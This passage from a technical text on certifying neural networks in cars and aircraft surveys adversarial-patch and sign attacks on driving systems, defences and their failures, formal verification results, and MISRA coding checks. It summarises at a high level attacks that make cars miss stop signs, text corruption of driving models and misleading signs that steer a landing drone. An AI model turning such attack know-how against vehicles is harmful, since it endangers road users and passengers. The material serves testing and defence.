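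In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred from one network to another. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, worked on none of the cars.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs explains much of the difference. In three of the four models, a sign shown for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed its position. An attack must therefore hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign from each of ten independent detection attempts, it has only a 35% chance of hiding it from all ten. When the researchers applied this criterion to white-box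 attacks on public networks, success rates fell from between 48% and 87% to between 5% and 45%. The same memory makes it easier to create a phantom sign, because one false detection is enough.

But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that failed had it. The tests were also limited to three runs per combination, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. Even when an attack failed in all three runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 63%.

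### Tests of complete driving systems

A misclassified sign or a missed object may not change what the car does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that attacks can cause misdetection rates above 70% and still have no effect once tracking, planning and control are included.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three complete driving programs in CARLA, a driving simulator. They assumed an attacker who knows the network's weights but can only place a printed pattern in the scene. Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three programs, while a patch of random noise, tested on one program, did not stop the car. Patterns designed to steer the car out of its lane changed the network's output, but in two of the programs the car did not follow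 that output because rules based on satellite positioning and conventional controllers overrode it. When the researchers switched off one program's rules, the attack succeeded.

Additional sensors gave less protection in another experiment. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (*AD²*, 2026) disturbed only the camera images of two driving programs that also use laser scanners. They simulated blur, electrical interference and false objects without knowing the programs' weights. The driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell by up to 99%. Both programs feed camera and laser data into a common network, so the laser data did not act as an independent check. They tested a single 1,130-metre route, and the worst result may not be typical.

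*Off the Rails* (2026) tested four planning networks that generate a path for the car. On one recorded drive, an optimised patch raised the collision rate of two of them from 16.7% to 33.3%, while a random texture had no effect on any network's rate. All the reported rates are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests they come from only a dozen or so scenes. Across all the drives, the patch had little effect on one of these two networks. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), attackers in simulation led a car to a destination of their choosing on 34 of 39 routes, which a test counting only collisions would have missed.

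Some newer driving networks also accept written or spoken instructions. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text input of Nvidia's Alpamayo models with spelling errors, scrambled words and odd capitals, and left the camera images unchanged. In simulation, this pushed the car significantly further off course in up to 72% of cases. The corruptions were random rather than searched for, so simple noise testing would have revealed the weakness. Filtering the text with simple rules removed much of the weakness.

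### Training on the worst case

The best-established defence is adversarial training. Where ordinary training minimises the average error over the examples, adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise the average of the worst error within the budget:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum of J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

For each training image x with correct answer y, an inner search looks for the change δ that increases the error most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. The search must be repeated after each adjustment because the δ that increases the error most depends on the weights.

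Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step attack for the inner search. Training this way reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size reduced it only to 86.2%. Later methods search in several steps to find changes that do more harm, but with ten steps, each weight update takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

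RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares such defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value by 8/255, about 3% of the full range. The leaderboard showed these results in April 2026:

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
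| Adversarial training without extra images, 2024 | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Top entry, 2024, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network from 2018 makes about two and a half times as many errors on ordinary images as the undefended one. The top entry, which uses a larger network and far more data, has almost closed this gap but still makes about a fifth more errors than the undefended one. An engineer building a pedestrian detector would have to weigh missing more pedestrians in everyday traffic against protection from an attack that may never happen.

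Even the best network misclassifies more than a quarter of images under attack, although the images are tiny and have only ten possible labels. This failure rate also applies only to the kind and size of change tested. A network that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone covers part of a sign, which is the more likely attack on a road.

### Why defences fail and what a credible test includes

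Researchers have proposed many other defences, and a large number have failed once someone designed an attack specifically against them. Often the defence had only disabled the search for harmful input changes and left the network vulnerable to them.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels, 17 steps apart, before the image enters the network. Rounding usually removes a tiny change to a value, so the calculated slope is zero and the fast gradient sign method finds no direction, which makes the network appear robust. But an attacker can calculate the direction on the same network without the rounding. If the attacker then changes each value by eight steps, about 47% of the values cross to the next level and jump by 17 steps. The average change after rounding is still eight steps, so the defence achieves very little.

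RobustBench first applies AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks, and then records any lower score that a more specialised attack achieves. One defence's accuracy under attack fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the attack made more attempts. Another's fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers used images altered to fool the network it was based on. A third would have ranked first with 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its added processing step reduced this to 73.10%. Four published defences keep between 0% and 1.4% accuracy under attack.

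A network's score under attack is an upper limit on its robustness, because a better attack can only lower the score. Mathematical proofs can give a lower limit for some networks.

For a safety file, the test report should state the attack budget and what the attackers knew. At least some attackers should have had the network's weights and a full description of the defence, since secrets can leak and attacks developed on similar networks can carry over. The test should combine several methods, including some that don't use gradients, and people who did not design the defence should try to break it. Sahu and colleagues, for example, built a detector that sorts images into clean ones and three known types of attack, but its score on those types is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

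A few checks can expose a weak test. Accuracy should fall as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes to the image, and reach zero when there is no limit. White-box attacks should succeed at least as often as black-box ones. Adding more search steps should make little difference to the result. If it makes a large difference, the original search stopped too early.

When an attack fails, testers should find out why. Wong and colleagues' stopping patterns failed on one driving program until the researchers corrected them for the simulator's lighting. Without that correction, the team would have reported the program as resistant. Their steering attacks failed because protective rules blocked them, which the researchers confirmed by switching the rules off. Engineers can then test those rules separately as safety functions.

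The tests should also include the complete vehicle, with the same sensors, memory and software as the version on sale, and the team has to repeat them after retraining the network.

### An attacker has no failure rate

Safety standards assign rates to random hardware faults, but attacks are deliberate. A pattern of stickers that makes a network misread a road sign may have almost no chance of appearing by accident, so it adds almost nothing to a failure probability based on the operational profile. Once someone puts it on a sign, every passing car encounters it. Test records cannot show how often people will do this, and attacks may become more frequent after someone publishes a successful one.

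Redundancy also offers less protection against adversarial inputs. Two networks that rarely fail together in normal traffic may both fail on the same altered sign, because an attack that fools one can also fool the other. The failures then affect a whole fleet in the same place instead of being spread randomly across cars.

ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards that arise without a fault, excludes cybersecurity threats. It covers a network that misreads a stop sign because of ordinary graffiti, but if someone designed the graffiti to mislead the network, the case falls under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. The car behaves identically in both cases, so the safety and security teams need to share their test results.

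ISO/SAE 21434 replaces the failure rate with a threat analysis. For a car that stops at signs, it would run roughly as follows:

1. The analysts identify what needs protection, here the correct recognition of stop signs.
2. They describe the damage, a car driving into a junction without stopping, and rate its impact as severe because people could die.
3. They describe how an attacker could cause it, for instance by altering a sign.
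4. They rate how feasible the attack is. One permitted method considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the attacker would need.
5. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

The fourth step is the difficult one for a neural network. An attack that requires the secret weights and months of expert work gets a low feasibility rating. But if a pattern prepared on a public network also works on the car, the attack needs only a printer and a few minutes at the roadside. Wang and colleagues found both situations among four cars, and the published success rates did not predict which car would fail, so the analysts need to test their own vehicle.

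UN Regulation 155 requires this kind of analysis in the countries that apply it, including European Union countries, where it has covered all new cars since July 2024. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and an approval for each vehicle type. It must show the authority how it assessed the risks, which protective measures it chose and how it tested them. It must also monitor for attacks once the cars are on the road.

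Neither document mentions adversarial inputs, so neither specifies how large a perturbation to test, which attacks to use, or what accuracy under attack would be sufficient. An annex to the regulation lists threats such as forged messages and manipulated software updates. For these, the manufacturer can usually identify the flaw and correct it. Adversarial training reduces a network's vulnerability but doesn't eliminate it, so the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Monitoring is also harder, because a car that fails to recognise an altered sign may record nothing unusual. In aviation, the first standard for learned components excludes information security.

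### The dispute over the real risk

Sceptics point out that anyone who wants to cause a crash can cover or steal a stop sign without knowing anything about neural networks. Many research attacks assume access to weights that manufacturers keep secret. Cars may also have maps, sign memory and rules that limit the effect of a wrong output. The 28 failed combinations on commercial cars and the overruled steering commands support this view, as does the fact that the studies of successful attacks describe researchers' experiments rather than crashes.

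Others reply that a missing stop sign also affects human drivers, who are likely to report it. A sign that just seems to have graffiti on it could stay in place for weeks and mislead only certain cars. The low success rate on commercial cars is also less reassuring than it looks, because Wang and colleagues tested attacks published between 2018 and 2022 that nobody had adapted to those cars. Defences on the leaderboard looked much better before someone adapted an attack to them. Even without such adaptation, two of the six attacks succeeded every time against one of the two stop-sign functions.

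This is reason enough to require tests for a car that relies on its cameras and has no driver to correct it. The published success rates cannot replace those tests, because they may be far too high or too low for any given model.

There is less evidence on flight. Few people can place objects beside a runway without attracting attention, and ACAS Xu has no camera image to alter. An attacker would have to forge its input signals or break into the aircraft's systems, which is a more familiar security problem. Drones that choose a landing place by camera are easier to attack. The Decoder reports tests in which signs with misleading text made a drone land on an unsafe roof 92% of the time.

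## Proving properties of a network

When an attack on a network fails, a better attack may still succeed. A proof can settle the question for a limited set of inputs, because it shows that none of them, tried or untried, makes the network break a given rule. Researchers call this formal verification. The statement to prove has this general form:

for every input x in region X, the output f(x) lies in Y

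For the battery monitor, X could contain every pair of readings at least 5 °C apart, and Y could contain every output of at least 5. One proof then covers infinitely many pairs. No proof exists for the faulty version with a weight of 0.5, and attempting one would produce a counterexample such as 64 °C and 71 °C.

For an image classifier, X usually contains all images within a distance ε of one correctly classified image, and Y contains the outputs that score the correct class highest. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls this property local robustness and calls the largest ε for which it holds the maximal safe radius.

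A verifier is a program that attempts to prove a property of a network. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proven. A complete verifier always reaches a verdict if it has enough time, while an incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown".

### Two units and two cases

Suppose both inputs of the two-unit monitor lie between 0 and 1, and engineers want to prove that the output y is at most 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes lower and upper bounds for each unit in turn. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first hidden unit lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the property, because the method doesn't account for the fact that both units depend on the same inputs and can never be positive at the same time.

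Splitting the input region into two cases solves this. If x1 is at least x2, the second unit is off and y = x1 − x2, which lies between 0 and 1. If x2 is at least x1, the first unit is off and y = x2 − x1, which also lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so y is at most 1.

Each additional ReLU unit can double the number of cases a proof must cover. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as many logic and scheduling problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

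Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take the condition "a or b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU unit is enough to compute

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. For a puzzle with n such conditions, the network adds up n of these results, and the sum reaches n only if some choice of values satisfies all the conditions at once. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. This is a statement about the worst case, and the networks that engineers train may be much easier.

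### ACAS Xu and the Reluplex solver

ACAS Xu tells a drone whether to turn to avoid another aircraft. It can advise "clear of conflict", which means no turn, or a turn to either side at 1.5 (weak) or 3 (strong) degrees per second. Its developers computed the best advice in advance for many situations and stored it in a table. The table needed over 2 GB, which raised concern because certified aircraft computers have limited memory.

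Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table. There is one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude. Each network takes the other five quantities (the distance, two angles and two speeds) as inputs and gives every advisory a score. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Together, the networks take up less than 3 MB.

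Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, which also give advice in all the situations between those tested. They wrote a verifier, Reluplex, that searches for an input that violates the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, and treats the values before and after each ReLU as two separate variables. Reluplex lets these pairs temporarily break the ReLU function and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into separate "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times. Often, after it had split about 10% of the units, the limits on the variables determined whether each of the others was on or off.

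The researchers checked ten properties:

| Situation and required advice | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: a turn | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
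| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly: a turn | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
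| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, different previous advisory: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The 35 refutations of property 2 revealed a mistake in the requirement. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour is acceptable. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, an input for which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

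Reluplex took much longer to prove local robustness over larger regions. Around one input point, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 4 hours for a radius of 0.1.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most leading verifiers now start from better bounds and split only where they must. Suppose the sum z that enters a ReLU unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, so that the unit may be on or off. A straight line through the two end points is never below the ReLU:

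ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

A second line, α · z with α between 0 and 1, is never above the ReLU function, max(0, z). The verifier passes both lines from layer to layer, as formulas in the original inputs, until they bound the network's output from above and below.

In the two-unit network, l is −1 and u is 1 for both units, so the upper lines are h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. Adding them cancels the readings and gives y ≤ 1. This proves the property without any split because the lines keep the relationship between the two units, which interval arithmetic loses.

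The lines only approximate the ReLU. At z = 0 the upper line gives 0.5 where the ReLU gives 0, and such gaps can add up over many layers until the bound is useless. The verifier then uses branch and bound. It picks an undecided unit and considers "on" and "off" separately, which removes the gap for that unit and tightens the bounds on later ones. It drops each branch it can prove and splits the rest again, until no branches remain, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out. Units that stay on or stay off throughout the region never need a split, so a large network can be easier to verify over a small region than a small network over a large one.

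The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes α to get the tightest bounds and includes each on-or-off decision when calculating them. It runs on a graphics processor, which can handle many branches at once.

### How large a network the tools can handle

The yearly competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on equal-cost hardware. The latest results are in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Eleven teams entered, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Whoever proposes a set of problems also chooses its time limits.

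The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of those problems concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and without them the share is 91%. A selection shows how the results vary:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
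| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | About 6 minutes on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

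The ACAS Xu results include the five cases on which Reluplex timed out. For property 1, Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per network. Several of the 2026 tools solve many ACAS Xu problems in a few seconds, though on much faster hardware.

Levy and Perl argue for statistical sampling partly because, they write, exact proofs become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That is no longer true in general, since α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties for VGG-16, which has about 13.5 million ReLU units. But these properties concern small changes to single images, in some cases to one pixel, so most units probably never switch between active and inactive. Levy and Perl's claim is closer to the truth for properties that cover a large part of a network's input range.

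The results for traffic-sign networks are a warning for carmakers. These networks use weights restricted to +1 and −1, which suits small onboard computers, and they correctly recognise up to 96% of German signs. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 36. Some of the properties allowed image changes of only one step on the colour scale.

The share of problems solved also depends on how the proposers chose them. For the two sets of small photographs, they removed images that a basic method could already prove, which made the sets harder. But they had also trained the networks in a way that makes proofs easier and reduces accuracy. One of the competition's networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, recognises 57.2% of ordinary images and is provably robust to changes of 8/255 on 35.5%. The best network on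 the RobustBench leaderboard scores about twice as high under attack. A stronger attack could lower that score, whereas the 35.5% is guaranteed if the verifier has no bugs.

That proviso matters, because eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times, and the winner did so once. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, but no other tool managed more than 123, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors in the main track, although its developers generated it in two months with an AI coding assistant. An engineer who relies on a verifier needs evidence that it is trustworthy, and safety standards call the process of establishing this "tool qualification". One solution is for the verifier to write out each proof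 for a much simpler program to check, and the organisers hope to require this eventually.

Rounding can also make the results unclear. In a set of 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. The tools therefore contradicted each other on at least one problem, but none received a penalty. The rules accept a counterexample whose output misses the limit by up to 0.0001, because different programs round differently. For the same reason, a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the code that runs in the car.

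### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, classifies many noisy copies, and takes the most frequent answer. If this answer has a probability p above one half, no change to the image with a Euclidean size below R can alter the outcome of the vote:

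R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this formula in 2019. The formula holds because a change of size r only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case the winning share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

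The guarantee is probabilistic only because engineers have to estimate p by sampling. It covers the worst possible change within the radius, whereas the sampling that Levy and Perl propose estimates how often random changes cause an error.

With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, that permits a change of only 0.4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A sticker that changes a hundred values by half the range has a size of 5, far outside the radius. Taking more samples increases the radius only slightly. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the 3/n rule puts p above 0.99997 with 95% confidence, and the radius is about 4σ. A million matching copies raise it to 4.5σ. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but it obscures the pedestrian in the image.

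The guarantee applies to the vote over many copies of an image, not to the original network, so the car has to use the same vote while driving. With 1,000 copies of each image and 30 images a second, it would run the network 30,000 times a second.

### From one image to every pedestrian

A proof of local robustness covers one pedestrian in one image. Between two successive frames, the person and the car move, and many pixels change by more than the permitted 2/255. Even a million such proofs would therefore almost certainly not cover the next pedestrian the car meets. One set of competition problems, for indoor robots, uses camera movement instead of changes to individual pixels. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the permitted movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

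Perception has no formal specification, so engineers cannot choose a larger region such as "all images that contain a pedestrian". They can, however, put a network that generates images in front of the one they want to verify. In another set of problems, a generator produces a small picture of a vehicle from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats both as a single network and checks the estimate over a range of distances and surroundings. The winner solved 20 of these 21 problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Such a proof covers many images at once, but only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that real roads look like those images.

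Current driving models are also far larger than any network in the competition. One of Nvidia's Alpamayo models has about 10 billion parameters, over 70 times as many as VGG-16. Alpamayo is a transformer, so it multiplies computed values with each other, and straight lines enclose these products less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. The competition's robustness problems for vision transformers use two networks with at most 76,000 parameters, and the winner still left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved.

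### Proofs about the closed loop

Control networks avoid most of these difficulties because they have few inputs and each has a physical meaning. But proving a property of the network does not prove that the aircraft it steers is safe. Property 3 of ACAS Xu requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The formal version covers distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with each aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. At the same altitude, they would meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet to the side. If the network gave the wrong advice ten seconds earlier, the drone can still collide even though the network always satisfies the property.

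To rule out collisions, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's course and the new position becomes the next input. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this loop for the 45 networks. Their assumptions favoured the system: the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

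Their method works backwards from a collision, which they define as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet at the same altitude. They divide all such states into small cells. For each cell, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then run the networks to check whether their advice would have led to that cell. They repeat this second by second. If they reach a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, they have found a complete path from a safe start to a collision. If every path ends before reaching such a state, the system is safe.

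Bak and Tran rounded positions, headings and speeds before passing them to the networks, which kept the number of checks finite. When the rounded system failed, they made the rounding finer until they found cases in which the original networks also steered the drone into a collision. Proofs of the earlier properties had not ruled out these collisions. With tighter limits on the drone's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe. The method runs the networks without analyzing their internal structure, so their size hardly matters. It needs a small number of inputs, so it can't handle networks that take camera images.

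Other researchers build the movement of the vehicle into the network, so that an ordinary verifier can check the loop. Several problem sets in the 2026 competition use this idea:

- A network with 275 parameters combines a controller with a simplified model of a quadrotor drone. The verifier checks that an energy-like quantity always decreases, which means that the drone settles into a stable state. Two tools solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, and no other tool solved more than nine.
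- For nine control tasks with two to six state variables, the verifier checks that a system that starts in a safe set of states never leaves it. Three tools solved all 12 problems, half of them with counterexamples.
- A controller for taxiing aircraft receives generated camera images. The verifier checks that its commands stay close to those of a much simpler linear controller, which engineers can then use to analyse the aircraft's path. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, with 59 proofs.

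The quadrotor problems use a small trained network to model the drone's physics, so the proof holds for a real drone only as far as that network correctly predicts the drone's movement in wind, with a weak battery or with a damaged propeller.

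## Checking deep learning software against MISRA and other coding rules

Proofs about a neural network apply to a mathematical formula, but a car runs a program that computes that formula. An assessor will ask which coding rules the program follows. For C and C++, these are usually the MISRA guidelines, which restrict each language to its more predictable constructs.

### How a MISRA check works

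The project first determines which MISRA edition applies. MISRA (2025) published the current C edition, MISRA C:2025, in March 2025. The current C++ edition, MISRA C++:2023, dates from October 2023 and covers C++17. MISRA has since corrected it in TC1:2026, which adds no new guidelines.

A guideline is either a rule or a directive. Rules concern only the source code, so tools can usually check them. Directives also concern documents or the development process, and checking them takes some human judgement. SciTools' *MISRA C 2025*, a toolmaker's list, counts 223 guidelines in three categories:

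| Category | Guidelines | If the code breaks one |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 22 | The developer must change the code |
| Required | 154 | The developer must change the code or document a deviation |
| Advisory | 47 | The developer must record the violation but needs no deviation |

*MISRA Compliance:2020* sets out the rest of the procedure (MISRA, 2020). Customer and supplier may agree to make a guideline stricter, or to ignore an advisory one if they record why. They may not relax guidelines in the other two categories. The supplier then writes an enforcement plan that names a method of checking each guideline. The method can be the compiler, manual review, or a static analysis tool, which examines source code without running it. The supplier also needs evidence that each tool detects violations, for example from running it on small files that each break one guideline.

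Some rules are undecidable, meaning that no tool can determine for every program whether it complies. Rule 9.1, for instance, forbids reading a local variable before the program sets its value. If one function passes the address of an unset variable to another, compliance may depend on what the second function does at run time. The tool can then only report a possible violation, and someone has to investigate it or rewrite the code to remove the doubt.

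Tools also differ in how many rules they check. Klocwork's *MISRA C:2023 enforcement* reports that its analyser checks 193 of the 200 tool-checkable guidelines in the previous edition of MISRA C. According to Perforce's *MISRA C++:2023 Rule Enforcement*, the 2024 version of the same analyser checked only 125 of 175 rules for MISRA C++:2023, leaving 50 to another tool or to manual review.

A deviation record states which guideline the code breaks and where, in what circumstances this is acceptable, why it is necessary, and which precautions apply. MISRA accepts four kinds of reason: better overall code quality, access to hardware, violations that appear only when the project combines its code with outside code, and outside code that was not written to follow the guidelines. MISRA does not accept convenience as a reason, and does not allow a deviation where a reasonable alternative exists.

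The supplier finishes by writing a compliance summary with an entry for each guideline. A mandatory guideline can only be marked "compliant". A claim of compliance applies to one project, not to a whole company.

### One layer in C

In a fully connected layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a bias, usually followed by ReLU. The function below takes n inputs x, weights w and biases b, and returns m outputs y. Programmers often write it roughly like this:

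```c
 1  float *layer(float *x, float *w, float *b, int n, int m)
 2  {
 3      float *y = malloc(m * sizeof(float));
 4      if (!y) return NULL;
 5      if (n < 1) return NULL;
 6      for (int i = 0; i < m; i++) {
 7          float s = 0;
 8          for (int j = 0; j < n; j++)
 9              s += *(w + (i * n) + j) * x[j];
10          s += b[i];
11          y[i] = (s > 0) ? s : 0;
12      }
13      return y;
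14  }
```

The arithmetic is correct, but the function breaks at least eleven guidelines of MISRA C:2025:

| Line | Problem | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 8 | Uses plain `int`, whose size depends on the compiler | Directive 4.6 (advisory) |
| 1 | Leaves the inputs and weights open to change, without `const` | Rule 8.13 (advisory) |
| 3 | Takes memory from the heap at run time | Rule 21.3 and Directive 4.12 (required) |
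| 3 | Converts an untyped pointer into a pointer to `float` | Rule 11.5 (advisory) |
| 3 | Multiplies a signed number by an unsigned one | Rule 10.4 (required) |
| 4 | Compares a pointer with NULL without saying so | Rule 11.11 (see below) |
| 4, 5, 9 | Omits the braces | Rule 15.6 (required) |
| 5 | Returns without releasing the memory from line 3 | Rule 22.1 (required) |
| 7 | Assigns an integer to a floating-point variable | Rule 10.3 (required) |
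| 9 | Finds the weight by adding to a pointer | Rule 18.4 (advisory) |
| 11 | Compares a floating-point number with an integer | Rule 10.4 (required) |

Some of these are matters of style, but line 3 can cause a serious failure. If a fault elsewhere sets m to −1, the computer converts it to a huge unsigned number, and on a 64-bit machine the program tries to allocate about 18 billion gigabytes. Line 5 leaks memory when a layer receives an empty input. A layer with 1,000 outputs loses 4,000 bytes each time, which adds up to 432 MB an hour at 30 empty inputs a second.

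The early returns in lines 4 and 5 would also have broken Rule 15.5, which advised a single exit at the end of each function, but the 2025 edition no longer applies this rule. Qt's *MISRA C:2025* warns that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 still encourage a single exit, and a project can bring the rule back. Vendors disagree on how some rules are categorized. SciTools lists Rule 11.11 as required, while LDRA's *MISRA C 2025* (2025) lists it as advisory, so an assessor should check MISRA's own text.

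None of the violations concerns a mandatory guideline. On paper, the developer could keep the whole function and write deviations for the required ones. A deviation for `malloc` should fail, though, because there is a reasonable alternative. The size of every layer is known before the car leaves the factory, so the program can use arrays of fixed size. This version does so, with the weights of the battery monitor's two hidden units:

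```c
#include <stdint.h>
#include "layer.h"  /* declares layer; defines N_IN and N_OUT as 2U */

void layer(const float x[N_IN], float y[N_OUT])
{
    static const float w[N_OUT][N_IN] = {{1.0F, -1.0F}, {-1.0F, 1.0F}};
    static const float b[N_OUT] = {0.0F, 0.0F};

    for (uint32_t i = 0U; i < N_OUT; i++)
    {
        float s = b[i];

        for (uint32_t j = 0U; j < N_IN; j++)
        {
            s += w[i][j] * x[j];
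        }
        y[i] = (s > 0.0F) ? s : 0.0F;
    }
}
```

The caller now supplies the output array, so the function does not allocate heap memory. Plain `float` is acceptable because, as LDRA explains, the 2025 edition removed floating-point types from Directive 4.6.

### The same check with wrong weights

Suppose someone replaces all four weights with 0.0F. The layer returns zeros for every input, so the battery monitor stays silent even with one sensor at 20 °C and the other at 90 °C. The code still passes because the checker can't detect wrong weights. It can detect a missing weight, so if someone deletes one, it reports a partly filled array under Rule 9.3. MISRA prints a disclaimer that adherence "does not in itself ensure error-free robust software".

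Even with the correct weights, the function isn't safe. A broken sensor may deliver NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point code for an invalid value. Any test of whether NaN is greater than zero comes out false, so both units return 0 and the monitor reports that the sensors agree. *MISRA Compliance:2020* calls for projects to document how they avoid run-time errors, for example by checking the range of inputs. In this case, someone has to think of adding the check to the code that calls the function.

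The guidelines do address memory safety well. In an addendum to the 2025 edition, MISRA compared them with 42 entries on memory safety from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It rated its coverage as strong for 37 and weak for the other five, which include integer overflow and the use of null pointers. MISRA made this assessment itself, alongside an argument that C remains suitable for critical software. Memory errors matter for neural networks too, because a stray write can corrupt the weights of a network that passed all its tests.

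### Why frameworks are far from compliance

PyTorch and TensorFlow were built for research and data centres. The obstacles below follow from their design, not from a published count of violations.

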